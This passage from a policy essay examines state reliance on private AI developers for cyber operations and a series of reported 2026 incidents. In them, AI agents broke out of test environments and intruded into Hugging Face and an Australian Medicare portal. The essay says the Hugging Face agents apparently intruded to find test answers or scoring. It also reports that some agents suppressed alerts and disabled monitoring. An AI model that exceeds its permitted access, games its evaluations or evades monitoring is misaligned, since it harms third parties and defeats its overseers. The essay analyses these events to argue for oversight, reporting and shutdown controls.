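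On balance, companies should be able to set a few fixed limits before a model enters service, and a government that can't accept them should buy elsewhere. If the government instead punishes the company by harming its other business, the supply of models becomes less reliable, because other developers have to consider whether to risk selling to the Pentagon at all.

### Ukraine's private suppliers

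Ukraine learned early in the war how much it depended on foreign companies. Hours before Russia invaded in February 2022, Microsoft detected malware designed to erase Ukrainian computers. The company warned the government and updated its security software within three hours. It then helped move Ukrainian government data to data centres abroad, where missiles could not reach it. No treaty entitled Ukraine to Microsoft's support, which the company valued in November 2022 at more than $400 million in total, including free services promised for 2023.

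Starlink, the satellite internet service that SpaceX runs, kept Ukrainian troops connected, but Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, limited how they could use it. In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack Russia's fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones that relied on Starlink. Musk said he refused an emergency request to switch on coverage there because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. According to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, the Russian ambassador in Washington had told Musk that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response.

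If that account is right, Russia used a businessman's fear of escalation to limit what Ukraine's armed forces could do. Deterrence theory usually assumes that the government receiving a threat decides how to respond, but here the businessman's decision prevailed even though Ukraine's government wanted to go ahead. An adversary could threaten an AI developer in the same way, perhaps by pointing out that its data centres abroad would be within range.

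The Pentagon's 2023 contract for Starlink services in Ukraine gave governments more say, but private decisions still mattered. In February 2026 SpaceX restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones. So a company's control can hurt either side, and the company's owner may change his mind.

Starlink's satellite service stops when the operator turns it off, but an AI model installed on a classified network keeps working. Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud is closer to Starlink, because its users need continued access to a hosted service. The copies of Claude that the Pentagon was removing in 2026 were closer to purchased equipment. The developer's power over users of such a copy comes from being able to withhold the next model, which matters a great deal because a leading model can fall behind within months.

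### Privateers and trading companies

States have depended on private force before. When the Spanish Armada sailed against England in 1588, only 34 of the nearly 200 ships in the English fleet belonged to Queen Elizabeth I. The next year she ordered Francis Drake and John Norreys to destroy the Spanish warships being repaired in northern Spain. Private investors had paid for much of the expedition and wanted plunder. Drake and Norreys attacked Corunna and Lisbon instead, and most of the warships survived.

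In *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity* (2022), Florian Egloff uses this period to understand modern hacking. He places a group he calls semi-state actors between navies and pirates. It included privateers and the great trading companies, such as the English East India Company. The trading companies had their own interests and sometimes their own armies, and they alternately cooperated and competed with their governments. Egloff compares some criminal and patriotic hackers to the privateers, and large technology companies to the trading companies.

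An AI developer resembles the East India Company more than it resembles a privateer. The contractors in the August 2026 programme against foreign criminals resemble privateers, since they attack targets that officials have approved. But a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI has millions of other customers and its own policy on how they may use its product. The comparison has limits, because the East India Company governed territory and fought wars, and AI developers do neither.

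Governments gradually reduced their dependence on privateers by building permanent navies, which took generations and a lot of tax revenue. While they relied on privateers, they had to accept that the captains were difficult to call off and that some turned to piracy when peace ended their licences. A government that wanted frontier AI would face a similar choice between paying for its own supply and tolerating a supplier's independence.

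### Four ways to get the capability

| Option | Credibility of the threat | Accountability | Company's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several developers | Good if the models are close substitutes and the limits are known in advance | Legislators and courts can examine the terms, unless they are secret | High, since a company can decline |
| Compulsory powers | Strong on paper, but doubtful if the company sues or its engineers leave | Depends on judges acting quickly | Low |
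| Copies the government runs itself | Strong at first, then weaker as the copy ages | Only the government sees how it uses the model | Moderate, since the company gives up control on delivery |
| Models the state builds | Independent of any company, but the models would probably lag | Rests entirely on oversight within government | High, though the state would compete for staff and chips |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first, a power that looks attractive in an emergency. No court has decided whether the president could also use it to make a developer remove restrictions or retrain a model. The developer could seek an injunction during the crisis, unwilling engineers could work slowly without breaking any order, and adversaries would notice the dispute.

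Running copies on government machines solves the immediate problem of refusal, except for refusals that the developer has trained into the model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, so they can look for such refusals in advance. But the developer can no longer see misuse of these copies. Anthropic caught the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because it could see its customers' instructions, and it would not see an American official doing something illegal on a classified network. An inspector general or a court with access to the logs would have to look for misuse instead.

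If the state built its own model, no company could veto its use, but the government would have to match private salaries and chip spending year after year. Adapting open-weight models would be cheaper, and nobody can withdraw weights that the government already holds. The Pentagon's agreements with Nvidia and Reflection suggest a move in this direction. But an adversary can download the same weights, so they offer little advantage unless the government adds something of its own.

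A government would probably do best to contract with at least two leading developers, secure the right to keep running its copies of their models for a fixed period after a contract ends, and hold a capable open-weight model in reserve. The contracts should state every limit on use before a model enters service and bar developers from requiring case-by-case permission during an operation. Legislators should see the terms, even if the public can't. Under these terms, companies could still refuse future work but couldn't suddenly refuse in a crisis.

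Most other governments have fewer choices because they would be borrowing from a foreign company. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI has cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Germany. If Japan relied on an American model for operations under its new cyber defence law, an adversary might doubt whether both the developer and the US government would allow a particular operation.

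## When a company's own AI agents are the intruders

In 2026, several developers' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests without being told to. A government that borrows an AI model for hacking has to worry about the opposite problem, that the model will refuse an order.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that someone had broken in. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

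IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed some 17,600 actions by about 700 agents between 9 and 13 July. The agents were active inside its systems for roughly two and a half days and opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to tests of hacking skill. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data.

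Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, investigated separately and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. On either account, the agents were using Hugging Face to get a better result. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

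The Australian intrusion did less harm but took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It opened non-public files, including aggregate statistics and lists of file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government gave parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Agency staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed its own delay to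 "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, he also said the agent's visits to three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". But according to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

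Other developers have had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. An article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists breaches at Meta among the year's early warnings. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

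The full number of incidents is uncertain. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but by mid-November it had published only 27 incidents. A loss of control isn't necessarily a break-in, so the larger figure isn't a count of successful attacks.

### Whom a threat could reach

In the worked example of deterrence, an attacker compares the expected gain from an attempt with the expected penalty. Nobody at OpenAI made that comparison before the agents entered Hugging Face, and the company gained nothing from the break-in. Since nobody there chose to break in, a larger penalty for hacking could not have deterred the company. Threatening the agents would also be pointless, because they have no money or liberty to lose.

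A deterrent threat can still affect the developer's earlier choices, such as which models to test, how well to isolate them, how closely to watch them and whether to continue after a warning sign. Staff may also remove a model's usual safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who had bypassed them. Much of the harm from an escape falls on people outside the company, so the developer has a reason to spend too little on isolation.

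OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack showed agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety. Both can be true, because a company can create the conditions for an accident without intending one.

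California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had left the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has tested these claims. Just Security gives a more sympathetic account, in which OpenAI took active steps to contain the models. If California can prove there were earlier warnings, though, OpenAI had to decide how to respond to them, and the threat of a penalty might have changed that decision.

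### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

Even between close allies such as Australia and the United States, an intrusion from one country into the other's government systems raises the question of whether the first country is responsible. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in 2001. A state is responsible for what its own officials do, but normally not for what private companies do, with three main exceptions.

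| Exception | What it requires | The Medicare intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Government authority | The law gives the company a government function, such as running a prison, and it acts in that role | OpenAI was doing its own research |
| Instructions, direction or control | The state tells the company to act, or controls the particular operation | No public sign that American officials knew of the test |
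| Adoption | The state afterwards accepts the conduct as its own | No public sign of this |

The test of control is strict. In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping the Contras did not by itself make the United States responsible for their abuses. A developer's contracts with the Pentagon would therefore not make its research an act of the American state.

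The answer could be different for contractors in the August 2026 programme against foreign criminals, because American officials approve and supervise their operations. If a contractor's agent strayed from an approved server in Moldova to one in China, lawyers would ask whether the error was incidental to the mission or clearly beyond it. The US government would find it much harder to deny responsibility for an incidental error than for a private company's test.

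A state may also be responsible for its own failure to stop harm by private parties. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice did not decide who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because it found that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Lawyers derive from this case a duty of due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

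Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and Japan have said that it does. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule, and the United States has not accepted one either. The norms that United Nations experts agreed on in 2015 include a similar but voluntary commitment. Australia says that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act from its territory if it knows of the act and is able to end it.

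Even on the stricter view, Australia would have a weak case over the June intrusion. There is no evidence that the American government knew about it while it was happening, and by September there was nothing left to stop. The case may become stronger after another year of such incidents, because Washington now knows that American developers' agents sometimes escape. But knowing about a general danger is different from knowing about a particular intrusion, and the *Tallinn Manual* says the duty does not require general preventive measures.

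### What Australia could ask for

The Trail smelter dispute fits the Medicare case better than the Albanian mines do, because it concerned a company that meant no harm. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 and in 1941 set rules for operating the smelter. It limited the principle to serious injuries with clear and convincing proof, so Australia would have little basis for demanding compensation for a few exposed file names. The operating rules are a more useful precedent than the compensation, though the US government would have to agree to similar rules.

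Australia could ask the United States to make American developers warn foreign victims promptly, and to name an office that would help those victims obtain records. The United States would have a reason to agree because it would want the same help if a French or Chinese developer's agent entered an American agency's network.

Australia could ask OpenAI to provide a complete record of what its agents did on Australian systems, pay for the investigation and name a direct contact for the future. OpenAI has already taken some steps voluntarily. It offered evidence in its first email, and The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that it apologised and announced an Australian task force in late September.

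Criminal law has so far added little pressure. Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether OpenAI broke the law. But federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says the agent broke no current law, but that cannot be established without an investigation. Australian hacking offences generally require intent, though federal law can sometimes attribute intent to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence.

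### Making the developer pay

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans a bill for 2027 and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The details are still open. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government did not release the review's findings, and that one recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting.

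The review also proposed options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. If an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for a company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI would remove the need to find someone who ordered the break-in. The trial would focus on the developer's safeguards, which a penalty can influence.

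California is using existing law to accuse OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of misled customers, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the fine.

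OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seems to single out one company for a challenge that every major developer has identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. His complaint about enforcement is fair, but it is a poor defence if the allegations are true. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

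Secrecy makes penalties hard to set. OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it admitted to. Suppose an escape does $10 million of harm and outsiders learn of one escape in three. The penalty for an escape they discover has to be $30 million for the developer to expect to pay for all the harm. But if a developer that reports its own escape also pays $30 million, it will do better to keep quiet and pay $10 million on average. The penalty for a developer that reports promptly therefore has to be below $10 million. Australia seems to be moving this way, since HeadTopics reports that companies there can expect some protection if they report promptly.

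Liability works less well for very small and very large harms. Hugging Face lost little that a court could easily value, while an agent that shut down hospitals might cause more damage than its developer could pay for. Regulators therefore need to be able to require better isolation before anybody is hurt.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that federal agencies now have to use for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control:

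1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and keeps them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes faults.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The one-page accord covers the right activity, since the escapes happened during training and testing. An auditor could check whether a test environment is isolated, whether an alarm stops an agent automatically, and whether the incidents in a company's records match those it has disclosed.

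However, the accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and failed to stop the fraud that destroyed Enron. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors. California has taken a smaller step for AI with laws signed in October that create a process for validating auditors.

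The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could spread good isolation methods. The meetings could also bring more lawsuits, because plaintiffs have already accused developers of breaking antitrust law by coordinating to slow AI development. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the audit requirement into law. The FRONTIER Act, now under consideration, includes independent evaluation. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

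### Stopping an agent quickly

Roberto Baldoni, who founded and led Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, makes a more immediate proposal in the CEPA article. Governments would define in advance when a provider may act against a dangerous agent on systems the provider controls. The provider could then revoke the agent's access, isolate its resources, suspend it or put it into a safe mode without waiting for an official. These measures are narrow and reversible. If stopping the agent required going further, such as entering a third country's systems, public authorities would take over.

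This division of work avoids the main danger of hack-back, because the provider never enters anyone else's computer. It also takes advantage of how quickly a company can act on its own systems.

A developer doesn't need permission to stop its own experiment, though. On 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of California's complaint, the company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. The agents in the Hugging Face case averaged roughly 150 recorded actions an hour over five days. At that rate, a two-hour delay would allow about 300 more actions.

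The government should therefore require developers to stop their own agents automatically. Permission would be more useful to a cloud company that hosts somebody else's agent, because the company may face a breach of contract claim if it suspends a customer's agent by mistake. A clear legal threshold would protect the company when it acts in good faith, provided the customer can appeal quickly.

Automatic shutdown also needs monitoring that the agents can't reach. According to Scripps News, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The monitoring and the shutdown control should therefore run on separate systems. Baldoni adds that governments need enough technical skill to judge what companies tell them; without it, "public authority exists only on paper".

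### An accident that looks like an attack

Hugging Face and Australia could wait for an explanation, but a government in a military crisis might not be able to. Suppose China is holding large exercises around Taiwan when an American developer's agent, looking for shipping statistics, breaks into the network of a Chinese port. Chinese analysts trace the intrusion to American cloud servers. They see hundreds of agents working together and know that the developer has a Pentagon contract, so they could reasonably suspect preparations for a blockade.

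The American president could truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, but might be unable to explain it if the developer had not yet noticed it. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack eight days after the recorded activity ended. It told Australia about the Medicare intrusion after 83 days, far longer than the 13 days the Cuban missile crisis lasted.

A true explanation also becomes harder to believe as tension rises. Suppose that in normal times 10 of every 100 such intrusions are accidents. If hostile intrusions triple in a crisis, from 90 to 270, and accidents stay at 10, fewer than 4% of intrusions are accidents. China would then have good reason to doubt an American claim that an intrusion was accidental, even when the claim was true.

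Because real accidents happen, governments can also claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. Baldoni wants investigators to establish whether someone ordered an agent's behaviour, the agent acted unexpectedly, or an outsider hijacked it. The victim's records may look the same in all three cases. The developer's logs could show which one occurred, but a hostile government would not accept logs on trust from a company that works for the Pentagon.

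In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November. A channel could give officials time to check an explanation before they respond, but earlier messages between rivals have not always got through. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

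To avoid such failures, each government would need staff who answer at any hour and can reach both military commanders and AI developers. Developers would have to tell their own government within hours if one of their agents broke into a foreign network, even before they understood what had happened. The warning to the other government should list which servers the agent used, when it was active and whether it has stopped, because that government can check those details against its own records. Allies need the same arrangement, since Australia's warning sat in a mailbox that staff checked once a day.
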